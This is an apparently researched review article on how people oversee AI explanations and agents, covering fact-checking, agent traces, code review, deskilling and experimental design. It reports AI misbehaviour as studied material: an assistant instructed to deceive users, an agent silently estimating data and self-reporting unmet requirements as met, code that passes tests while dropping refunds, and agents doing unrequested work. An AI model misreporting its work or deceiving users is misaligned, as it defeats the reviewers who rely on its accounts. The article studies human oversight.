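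The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and sent the rest to people.

They then tested which parts of the fact-checker's output helped on those 280 sentences. One group had no help, and nine others saw different parts of the output, with about 72 people per group. The table compares some of these groups with the unaided one.

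| Shown to participants | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
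| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

People who saw quotations, reasoning and a verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, the highest rate of any group, but they lost that advantage by following the AI when it was wrong. Adding a confidence score to the full explanation did not prevent this. People over-relied on the AI even though they saw warnings in several places that its information could be misleading.

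With only the search results and quotations, people got 79.3% right when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% without help. When the AI was wrong, they got 64.0% right, compared with 61.5% without help. The quotations came word for word from web pages, so participants could judge the source. Quotations can also be useful when the AI's verdict is wrong, if it made its mistake in reasoning about them.

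Only this kind of help significantly raised overall accuracy on these sentences (p = 0.023), and one such result among nine comparisons is modest evidence. The finding that a verdict alone did no clear harm is also weak, because the harm narrowly missed significance.

Jain and colleagues then recruited 264 people to judge sentences with the quotations and combined their majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts. The combination was right on 91.3% of all the sentences, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. But the unaided judgments came from an earlier round, so practice may explain part of the gain. The quotations also showed no benefit in a later round, once people had become better at the task.

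*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern. People answered 122 questions on which an AI was unsure, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers made people more accurate when the AI was right but brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong. This difference did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers.

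### Reviewing what an agent did

An agent's record is harder to check than a single answer because an error in any one of many steps can spoil the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and runs code. Each experiment involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

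In the first experiment, participants ran the agent themselves and could inspect its written steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer. Many participants found the agent's record long and repetitive.

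The second experiment tested three shorter summaries of completed tasks:

- a flowchart of the agent's main steps;
- a paragraph about the result, with links to screenshots;
- a specification, which listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made.

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the specification. The specification also took the longest, at almost nine minutes per task. Each type of summary came with different tasks, so some types may have had easier errors. Several participants who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable, which may explain why the flowchart did badly.

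For the third experiment, the researchers built a new interface around the specification and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight completed tasks, four with this interface and four with the standard record. Half of the answers were wrong. The table gives effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

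| Measure | Standard record | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when an error was found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The small gain in accuracy came from accepting more correct answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. They accepted all 24 correct answers with the new interface and 22 with the standard record.

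An experiment with twelve people can show very little about effects of this size. Even with each person using both interfaces, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.18 standard deviations with the same probability would take roughly 240 people. The interval for the effect on accuracy includes both a moderate loss and a large gain.

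The gain in speed is also uncertain, because its interval includes zero, and it was measured only on the errors that participants found. Across all the tasks, the new interface saved about 12 seconds. The rise in confidence barely passes the usual threshold, and the calculation treats the 22 missed errors as if each came from a different person. Accounting for repeated judgments by the same person could easily give an interval that includes zero.

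The rise in confidence is still worth testing in a larger experiment because it has a plausible cause. The researchers prepared the specification by hand from the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green check mark beside that requirement. A reviewer who trusts the check marks is therefore relying on the agent's account, even though they look like the results of an inspection.

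### Tests that could not reveal the bug

Reviewers of an agent's code can run it, so they don't have to rely on the agent's account. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six tasks, writing short Python functions with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

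Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had complete results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that their code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking went wrong:

1. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the automatic checks.
2. In 40, they examined a risk related to the task's requirements. Most of the others reran a supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code.
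3. In 35, they produced evidence that could reveal the defect.
4. In 30, they recognized the defect.
5. In 26, they fixed it. Participants fixed two more defects without going through these stages.

One function was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning an example without a refund would not expose the error, but testing a $50 charge with a $50 refund would, because the code would return $50 instead of zero. To choose that test, the reviewer must first think about refunds.

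Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of this difference is the time it takes to fix a bug. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the share fixed varied from 8% to 75% between tasks.

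This experiment did not compare explanations, so it can't show which kind would have helped. But participants most often missed a defect because they had not tested anything relevant to it, so a list of untested requirements might help more than a longer account of how the agent wrote the code. When a defect made the automatic checks fail and a comment pointed to the problem, participants readily identified it.

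### When a trace can be checked

A reviewer can check a trace if its important steps point to an outside source, such as a web page, a passage or a test result. Checking that source must take less effort than redoing the task, and a wrong step must look different from a right one. Without an outside source, the explanation can only make the answer more or less convincing. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested this situation by giving participants no way to verify an AI's answers. Both reasoning traces and explanations that a model wrote afterwards made people more likely to accept the answers, whether the answers were right or wrong.

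Many traces mix steps that a reviewer can check with steps that they can't. Suppose a language model flags the order for two phones because the names on the card and the account differ and because the order resembles earlier frauds. After confirming the first reason, the reviewer may also believe the second, which they can't check. Some participants in the third agent experiment made a similar mistake. They checked the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere.

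Even checking every step won't reveal an error that comes from something the agent failed to do, because every recorded step can be accurate while the answer is wrong. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, the agent usually went wrong because it had not scrolled down to the appetizer section. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the ticket price, and only two of the 12 participants noticed.

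A list of assumptions can help reviewers notice some of these omissions, and participants liked having one. However, the researchers wrote the lists themselves, and an agent that has overlooked an assumption may not be able to list it. To find the error, the reviewer has to work out from the task what a correct answer requires, as a programmer does when testing a charge with an equal refund.

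## How do reviewers change as they use an AI tool?

A fraud analyst may see thousands of explanations from the same model, but most of the experiments described so far tested people who had only just met the tool. Their behavior in the first hour may be a poor guide to the sixth month, because at least four things can change with use:

- The analyst learns to read the explanation. They notice, for instance, that flags resting mainly on the browser version are usually false alarms, and they overrule more of them.
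- The analyst learns to ignore the explanation because it rarely changes the verdict, but examines the payment as carefully as before.
- The analyst checks less. After weeks of correct flags, they trust the model and stop looking up addresses and order histories.
- The analyst loses skill. With the score always on the screen, they get less practice at recognizing fraud from the payment data, and do worse when the model is unavailable.

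Reviewers can get faster by reading the explanations better, ignoring them or checking less, so a fall in response time doesn't show which of these happened. The number of model errors they catch is more informative, because it should rise if they have learned to read the explanations, stay about the same if they have learned to ignore useless ones, and fall if they check less. A loss of skill may not show up until they work without the tool.

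### Practice with the answers

Two experiments described earlier show that people can learn to use an explanation. In one, studying heatmaps helped people predict the husky-and-wolf classifier's output. In the other, nearly half of the people shown fully correct heatmaps learned to predict how the AI would classify jagged curves.

Both experiments gave participants the model's answers during practice, but reviewers need to know whether the model was right, and they often find out for only some cases. A merchant hears about an approved fraud when the cardholder disputes the charge, but may never learn that a blocked order was legitimate. An analyst in that position could become very familiar with the explanations without getting better at spotting false alarms.

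### Skipping explanations that confirm a first view

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations with 283 online participants, who predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and chose again. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts had mattered most to it, shown as colored highlighting in the student's data, a bar chart or a text.

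In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations. It told the reader to pick the option that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it. A few may have read it and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong, but people spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 45% of cases, which also suggests that they read little.

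In the case with the hidden instruction, everyone's first choice had matched the AI's suggestion. This probably explains much of the failure, because throughout the experiment people spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

Skipping the explanation usually did no visible harm. When people made their final choice in under two seconds, they were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% when they took more than 20 seconds, probably because they spent longer on harder cases. But the published rates imply that the person and the AI agreed at first in roughly 60% of cases, and that both were wrong in about a sixth of those. People almost never changed their minds after the AI had agreed with them, and an explanation could have exposed these shared errors only if people read it.

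Spillner and colleagues found good evidence that people skip explanations, but they didn't show that people learn to skip them. They did not compare early tasks with late ones, so participants may have skimmed from the start. Participants also got no feedback on whether their answers were right, so they could not find out whether reading more carefully would have helped.

The same data contain a hint that experience improves reliance. When their own first choice had been right, participants who had used AI before switched to the AI's wrong suggestion 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for those who had not. They were also slightly less willing to follow the AI when it was right, so some of this is general skepticism. Text explanations produced the clearest difference:

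| Shown a text explanation | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

People without AI experience followed wrong suggestions almost as often as right ones, while experienced people were somewhat better at telling them apart. But with bar charts, experienced people followed wrong suggestions more often than right ones (59.0% versus 53.0%). These subgroups are small, and people who have used AI differ from others in many ways, so this is weak evidence that practice taught people to read explanations.

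### From watching the video to asking the AI

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) shows the change over time, although the experiment tested AI assistance without explanations. The 917 participants answered questions about short news and history videos in three rounds. Some had only the videos, while the others could also question an AI assistant that had access to the same videos.

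Participants with the assistant relied on it more in each round. From the first round to the third, the share of questions they answered by watching the relevant part of the video, without asking the AI, fell by 10 percentage points for videos under a minute and by 6 points for longer ones. The share they answered by asking the AI, without watching, rose by 15 points for the shorter videos and 17 points for the longer ones.

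This was a sensible way to save time while the assistant was right. For one group, however, the researchers had instructed it to give plausible wrong answers in the third round. These are the accuracy figures for the longer videos:

| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive assistant | 81% | about 20% |

People using the deceptive assistant did not watch the relevant part for 60% of the questions about longer videos. Average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 in every condition, so asking these people how sure they were would not have revealed the problem.

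A minority became suspicious. With short videos, 15.7% of answers in the deceptive condition came from people who asked the AI and then checked the video, compared with 7.9% when the assistant was helpful. With longer videos, the figures were 13.8% and 9.9%.

Møller and colleagues attribute the result to trust that people had built up in the first two rounds. Their experiment can't confirm this, because no group had a deceptive assistant from the beginning, and people might have believed one just as readily without the earlier rounds. The steady move from watching to asking is better evidence that people check less as they use a tool more, though some participants may have wanted to finish a paid task sooner.

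### When the tool gets worse

The trust a reviewer builds over months of good performance becomes harmful if the model deteriorates. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, reports a randomized experiment on this problem. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% at the start to about 58% in the last block.

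Only 6 of the 48 volunteered that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said so.

The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block and never in the last, so physicians could answer correctly in the last block only by overruling it. They did so more than half the time, but most still did not report that the system was failing. Rejecting individual answers is apparently not enough to make people conclude that the tool has stopped working. This matters for oversight because a reviewer who notices a general failure can warn the tool's other users.

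The experiment compared two ways of using AI assistance, not different explanations. One group gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, which designers often recommend to reduce overreliance. In the earlier experiment with sick aliens, people who answered first followed fewer poor recommendations. Among the physicians, answering first did not help. In the last block, that group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 physicians, the difference could be due to chance.

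The AI's reliability fell in a fixed order, so the physicians were also most tired and most used to the tool when reliability reached zero. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in that block. The fall in accuracy therefore can't be attributed entirely to the AI, and physicians might have scrutinized the AI more closely if it had been unreliable from the start. Neely adds that 38% of the participants were still in training and that real systems usually fail less abruptly.

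### Four weeks with a chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, studied people over a month and measured how well they did without the AI. Their 67 participants took part in three sessions, two weeks apart. Each session had three stages:

1. Participants judged four pairs of news headlines and images, two real and two fake, on their own.
2. They discussed each pair with a chatbot, which argued for the correct answer using evidence from web searches, and then judged it again.
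3. They judged new pairs without help.

The chatbot raised people's accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points on the pairs they discussed with it. But on the new pairs shown straight after the conversations, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of this decline was on fake items, and accuracy on real ones hardly changed. People had therefore become worse at telling real from fake, because if they had just become more willing to call things real, their accuracy on real items would have risen.

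It is less clear that the participants had lost a skill. The judgments at the start of each session are a better test of lasting ability, because participants had not used the chatbot for two weeks. Accuracy on these judgments was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, but the confidence interval ran from a drop of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, which is compatible with either no loss or a large one. Rani and colleagues suggest that the sharper decline after the conversations came partly from short-term dependence or mental fatigue.

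Nobody in the study did the same sessions without the chatbot, so boredom or harder items in later sessions could also have lowered accuracy. The researchers had removed every item the chatbot misjudged, so participants never had a reason to distrust it. Over the month, the share of their messages agreeing with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5%.

The study didn't test the effect of the chatbot's explanations, because everyone who saw its verdicts also saw its reasons. An exploratory analysis compared the chatbot's conversational strategies. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation but better afterwards on fake items they judged alone (a correlation of 0.29 for the later improvement). This fits the idea that people learn more when they do some of the work, but the researchers examined about 20 strategies, so a correlation of that size could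 easily arise by chance.

Participants' opinions were again unreliable. The researchers classed 27% of them as initially skeptical people who came to believe the AI was teaching them to detect false news.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that 19 doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI, before and after the centers introduced such software. In the later period, the AI was on some days and off on others.

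Before the AI tool was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without the tool, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years' experience on average.

The doctors did not choose which examinations to do without AI, which makes the comparison stronger. But it compares two different periods, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists general trends, different patients and the season as other possible causes of the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop.

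Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may have lost vigilance rather than ability. Someone used to seeing a marker on the screen may scan less carefully when no marker can appear. That seems more likely than losing a skill they had held for 28 years in about three months, and it would probably be easier to reverse.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

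| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The odds ratio for experienced doctors, comparing the last phase with the first, was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's adjusted odds ratio of 0.69 is below this range, so a decline of that size looks unlikely among the Norwegian doctors. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The difference almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination, so although the inexperienced doctors did not lose skill, it is unclear whether they learned anything lasting.

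Both results could be right. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimeters. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, which suggests that the adenomas doctors missed were mostly less serious. The Norwegian trial was also limited because every doctor went through the phases in the same order and the mix of patients changed along the way.

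Some researchers report that AI improves later performance. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the independent work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues, a reassuring signal. Six doctors are far too few to settle the question. Beginners and experts may well respond differently, since a marker on the screen can show beginners what to look for, which experts already know.

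All these studies tested a tool that marks suspicious spots, and none varied whether the tool also gave an explanation. They are therefore evidence about AI assistance in general. Researchers have not yet tested whether explaining why a spot is suspicious would protect a doctor's skill.

### How developers review coding agents

People who oversee agents every day have already developed routines. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents in their work, most of them daily. They found four shortcuts in how developers review an agent's finished code:

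- They treat the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did.
- They take passing tests as proof that the code is correct.
- They skim outputs, summaries and stated reasons for signs of trouble.
- They trust the agent when they don't know the subject themselves. One developer had released a feature in a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it looked fine.

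Most of the developers never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the rest only glanced at it. One was glad the reasoning was there but cared only about the result.

Each shortcut saves effort, as the cost-benefit account of checking would predict, but fails in a predictable way. The agent may not follow its plan. In the earlier coding experiment, the tests passed despite the ignored refunds. Developers defer to the agent in unfamiliar areas, where they are least able to notice its mistakes.

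Experience had also taught some developers to oversee agents better. One had learned not to leave whole projects to an agent, because decisions it made hours apart were inconsistent. Another had a sense of what the agent usually got right and wrong. A third had noticed that after half an hour to an hour, it began doing things nobody had asked for. Several broke the work into small pieces they could test separately. Some also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code that other people's systems depended on, while another let the agent run freely on prototypes.

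These are promising signs that practice can improve reliance, but they are all self-reported. The researchers interviewed each person once and did not measure how many errors each developer caught, so we can't tell from the interviews whether the shortcuts became more common with use or how much harm they did. The researchers also didn't compare explanations, since the plans, summaries and reasoning traces came with the tools. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

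### Does the design of agents wear down their overseers?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the way companies build agents erodes the abilities people need for oversight.

1. As an agent does more of the work, the person gets less practice and loses track of what is going on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.
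2. Agents produce more text and actions than anyone can follow, and they keep asking for permission. People grow tired and approve requests without thinking about them.
3. Developers may count those approvals as successes and train the next version on them. That would reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, and so make later reviews shallower still.

The evidence is weaker for each successive step. Studies of automation support the first, although the colonoscopy results conflict on whether skill declines. The evidence for the second comes largely from users' own reports and research such as the developer interview study, which Passi also co-wrote. Mitchell and colleagues call the third a potential feedback loop. They support it by comparing it to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, but don't measure the loop itself.

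They also answer critics who expect people to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize as they happen, and that agents improve faster than people can adjust. The developers' experience suggests that people do adapt somewhat. But the heart-sound experiment gives a reason to doubt that this will be enough, because what a reviewer has learned about a tool can go out of date without the reviewer noticing.

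They argue that better explanations and logs are necessary but insufficient, in reply to critics who think these will solve the problem. Reading an explanation critically takes attention and knowledge of the subject, and they expect heavy use of agents to wear down both. If they are right, an explanation that helps a new reviewer could help the same person less a year later. None of the studies described here followed reviewers with and without explanations for long enough to test this.

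Their proposed remedies include breaks, regular work without AI, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, though the heart-sound results cast some doubt on the last one. They also suggest monitoring review times, since shorter reviews with a steady approval rate may mean that reviewers are paying less attention. Reviewers who had become quicker at reading good explanations would produce the same pattern. Planting known errors in the agent's output, which they also propose, could distinguish the two cases, because only reviewers who had stopped paying attention would start to miss the errors.

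## Which experimental designs fail when reviewers adapt, and what repairs them?

If reviewers adapt during an experiment, the result for each explanation depends partly on when they saw it. Both fraud experiments have this problem because the analysts saw the screens in a fixed order.

### The order of the fraud experiments

In both experiments, the analysts worked first from the payment data alone, then with the model's score, then with explanations. In the 2022 experiment, SHAP was the first explanation method and the placebos came last. Analysts took 11 seconds longer per payment with SHAP than with random features. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspected that by the time the placebos appeared, analysts had become better at ignoring explanations, which weren't improving their decisions.

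The interviews make this plausible. One analyst said they gave up on explanations that made no sense and worked much faster as a result. Another read every explanation carefully and double-checked it.

The average times are weaker evidence because they include 600 seconds for each escalated payment. The escalation rate was 2 percentage points higher with SHAP than with random features, which adds 12 seconds to SHAP's average and accounts for the whole gap. The analysts themselves spent about 48 seconds per payment with SHAP, 49 with random features and 53 with irrelevant ones. They may have become more willing to decide without a senior colleague, but these times don't suggest that they had started skipping explanations.

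The experiment can't settle the question, because the explanation method and the amount of practice changed together. SHAP never came last and random features never came first, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of its position. Analysts also always had more practice when they saw the score than when they saw the data alone, which may explain some of their extra speed with the score.

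Jesus and colleagues ran the 2021 stages in sequence so that analysts could get used to the task before receiving more information. It makes sense to run the data-only stage first, because an analyst who has seen hundreds of explanations knows which features the model uses and can't forget them. The sequence also let the researchers use the first two stages to work out how many payments they needed for the third.

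That reasoning was weaker in 2022, when the same analysts had already worked with all three explanation methods. It also doesn't justify showing the methods in a fixed order. With three analysts and three methods, each analyst could have seen them in a different order, so that each method appeared once in each position. This would have taken almost no extra work, though the results would still have been rough with only one analyst per order.

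### Two equally good explanations

Suppose explanations A and B each raise a reviewer's accuracy by 6 percentage points on the payments where the reviewer reads them, and have no effect on the others. Reviewers see A in the first block, do something unrelated in the second, and see B in the third. They read 90% of the explanations in the first block but only 30% in the third. This decline could be sensible under the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, since reading takes effort and reviewers gradually learn how seldom it changes their verdict.

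The measured gain is the share of explanations read multiplied by the gain from reading. This is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 points for A and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points for B, so A appears three times as good as B.

The usual repair is counterbalancing, in which half of the reviewers see B first and A last:

| Explanation | Gain when shown first | Gain when shown last | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.4 points | 1.8 points | 3.6 points |
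| B | 5.4 points | 1.8 points | 3.6 points |

The averages now correctly rank A and B as equal. But the 3.6-point gain comes from reading 60% of explanations, which is typical of neither new reviewers nor those who have settled into a routine. If reading levels off at 30%, a company that buys the tool will gain 1.8 points. If it keeps falling by the same proportion each block, reviewers will read about 10% by the fifth block, and the gain will be 0.6 points. The experiment is consistent with both outcomes. Reporting each block separately would at least show the decline.

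### Why carry-over can survive counterbalancing

Counterbalancing ranked A and B correctly because both left reviewers equally willing to read the next explanation. Suppose instead that B's explanations don't help. Reviewers who start with B learn to expect little from explanations, and later read only 30% of A's. Reviewers who start with A keep reading but gain nothing from B's. A's advantage is then 5.4 points in the first block and 1.8 in the last. The counterbalanced average of 3.6 points understates A's advantage among new reviewers by a third.

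Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, derive a general formula for experiments in which everyone gets two conditions, with the order assigned at random:

$$\text{pooled estimate} = \tau + \frac{\delta}{2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the true effect, and $\delta$ is the difference in average carry-over between the two orders. In the example, $\tau$ is 5.4, and $\delta$ is −3.6 because starting with B lowers A by 3.6 points while starting with A does not affect B. Even large carry-over does not distort the comparison if it is the same on average in both orders.

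Ho and Min (2025) point out in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* that researchers usually can't verify this equality beforehand, and with explanations there is often reason to doubt it. Someone who has read an explanation of a chart may remember it after it is removed, while someone who saw the bare chart first has no explanation to remember.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 participants looked at seven charts explaining AI predictions, once without and once with a written explanation from a language model. The written explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by an average of 0.35 points on a five-point scale, but the gain varied with the order of the two viewings, from 0.455 points in one order to 0.247 in the other.

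Unequal carry-over could cause this gap, but so could a general drift in ratings between the two passes. Drift would increase the gain in one order and reduce it in the other. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't identify carry-over separately, so they also analyzed the first pass on its own. By Liu and Zhang's formula, carry-over would have to differ by 0.7 points between the orders to produce the whole effect. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference could still have distorted the effect's size.

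Researchers sometimes test for carry-over and combine the data from both periods if they find none. Liu and Zhang show why this is unsafe. They took data from a survey experiment with about 450 respondents and subtracted 0.20 points, on a three-point scale, from the second answer of everyone assigned to one of the two orders. The standard test did not detect the change. They prove that, under mild conditions, this test has less power than a test of the treatment effect that uses only the first period. A study large enough to detect carry-over reliably could therefore test the treatment effect without the second period.

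Liu and Zhang still recommend giving each person both conditions, because it makes estimates much more precise and many published conclusions hold up under plausible amounts of carry-over. They want researchers to argue in advance why carry-over should be equal, and to report how large a difference in carry-over would overturn the result.

Order effects can also be small. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box marking where a supposed AI had found a face, and either confirmed the box or moved it. In one experiment, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% halfway through, fell from 80% to 40%, or stayed at 60%, and nobody told participants about any change. The order had a small effect on how closely people agreed with the AI and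 small, inconsistent effects on the quality of their corrections.

This may be because participants could compare each box with the photograph, so they had little need to rely on their general impression of the AI. Order probably matters more for explanations that are hard to check, such as lists of weights.

### Short sessions and frequent errors

Most experiments end before a new tool becomes familiar. *Virtual Agent Tutors in Sheltered Workshops* (2025), a study of attention training, describes a novelty effect in which people's interest often declines over repeated sessions, and their performance with it, but notes that most studies cover only one session. Novelty can bias a result in either direction, because reviewers may read a new kind of explanation unusually carefully or may not yet understand it.

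In the 2022 fraud experiment, each analyst judged only about 170 payments per version of the screen, roughly two hours' work. With more time and the feedback they get at their real job, they might have learned to use the explanations better.

Experiments also tend to use AI systems that are wrong far more often than a company would tolerate, because researchers need errors for participants to catch. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) set their AI's accuracy at 70% to include enough errors without making the AI look too unreliable. The earlier sample-size example needed about 40 wrong outputs per arm. Collecting that many takes about 130 cases if the AI is wrong 30% of the time, but 2,000 if it is wrong 2% of the time.

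The risk is that frequent errors keep reviewers alert, as frequent cancers may have done for the radiologists who read mammograms in a laboratory. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. Students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when 10% of all the cells were cancerous, and missed a smaller percentage as that share rose. Combining seven students' votes did not help at the 10% share, because most students missed the typical cancerous cell. The experiments did not involve AI, and the fraud analysts did not show this pattern.

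### When participants won't work without AI

To find out whether AI helps, researchers need people to do some of the work without it. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found this increasingly hard to arrange when it measured how much AI speeds up software developers. In an experiment that began in August 2025, 57 experienced developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task.

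METR (2026) concluded that the data had become unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

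An experiment can miss a large effect if developers withhold tasks. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for four of ten tasks and makes no difference to the other six. If the developer submits only those six, the experiment will find that AI saves no time. METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from its earlier study and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger.

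METR is considering six alternatives. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, or give everyone fixed tasks so that nobody can hold tasks back. Assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or none would also stop people from choosing which tasks to withhold, but more people might refuse to join, and the experiment would have less statistical power. The other options are observing how developers already work, using questionnaires, and testing AI agents directly. These don't require anyone to give up AI, but they lack a randomized comparison between people working with and without it.

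METR varied whether people had access to AI, not whether they saw explanations. Reviewers are probably more willing to give up an explanation than the whole tool, so researchers can often still compare AI outputs with and without explanations. But they lose evidence on whether either arrangement beats a person working alone.

### Explanations chosen because people like them

Developers who choose among explanations by asking people which they prefer may end up testing the most persuasive one. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, the AI generated 50 outputs for each sentence. A second model, trained on people's preferences, then chose one to show participants from the outputs that agreed with the majority verdict. So when that verdict was wrong, participants saw the version of the wrong argument that the second model predicted people would like most.

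This may have contributed to overreliance on the full explanations. No group saw randomly chosen outputs, so the size of the effect is unknown. The preferences came from people trained in fact-checking, who may have favored careful reasoning as well as confident prose.

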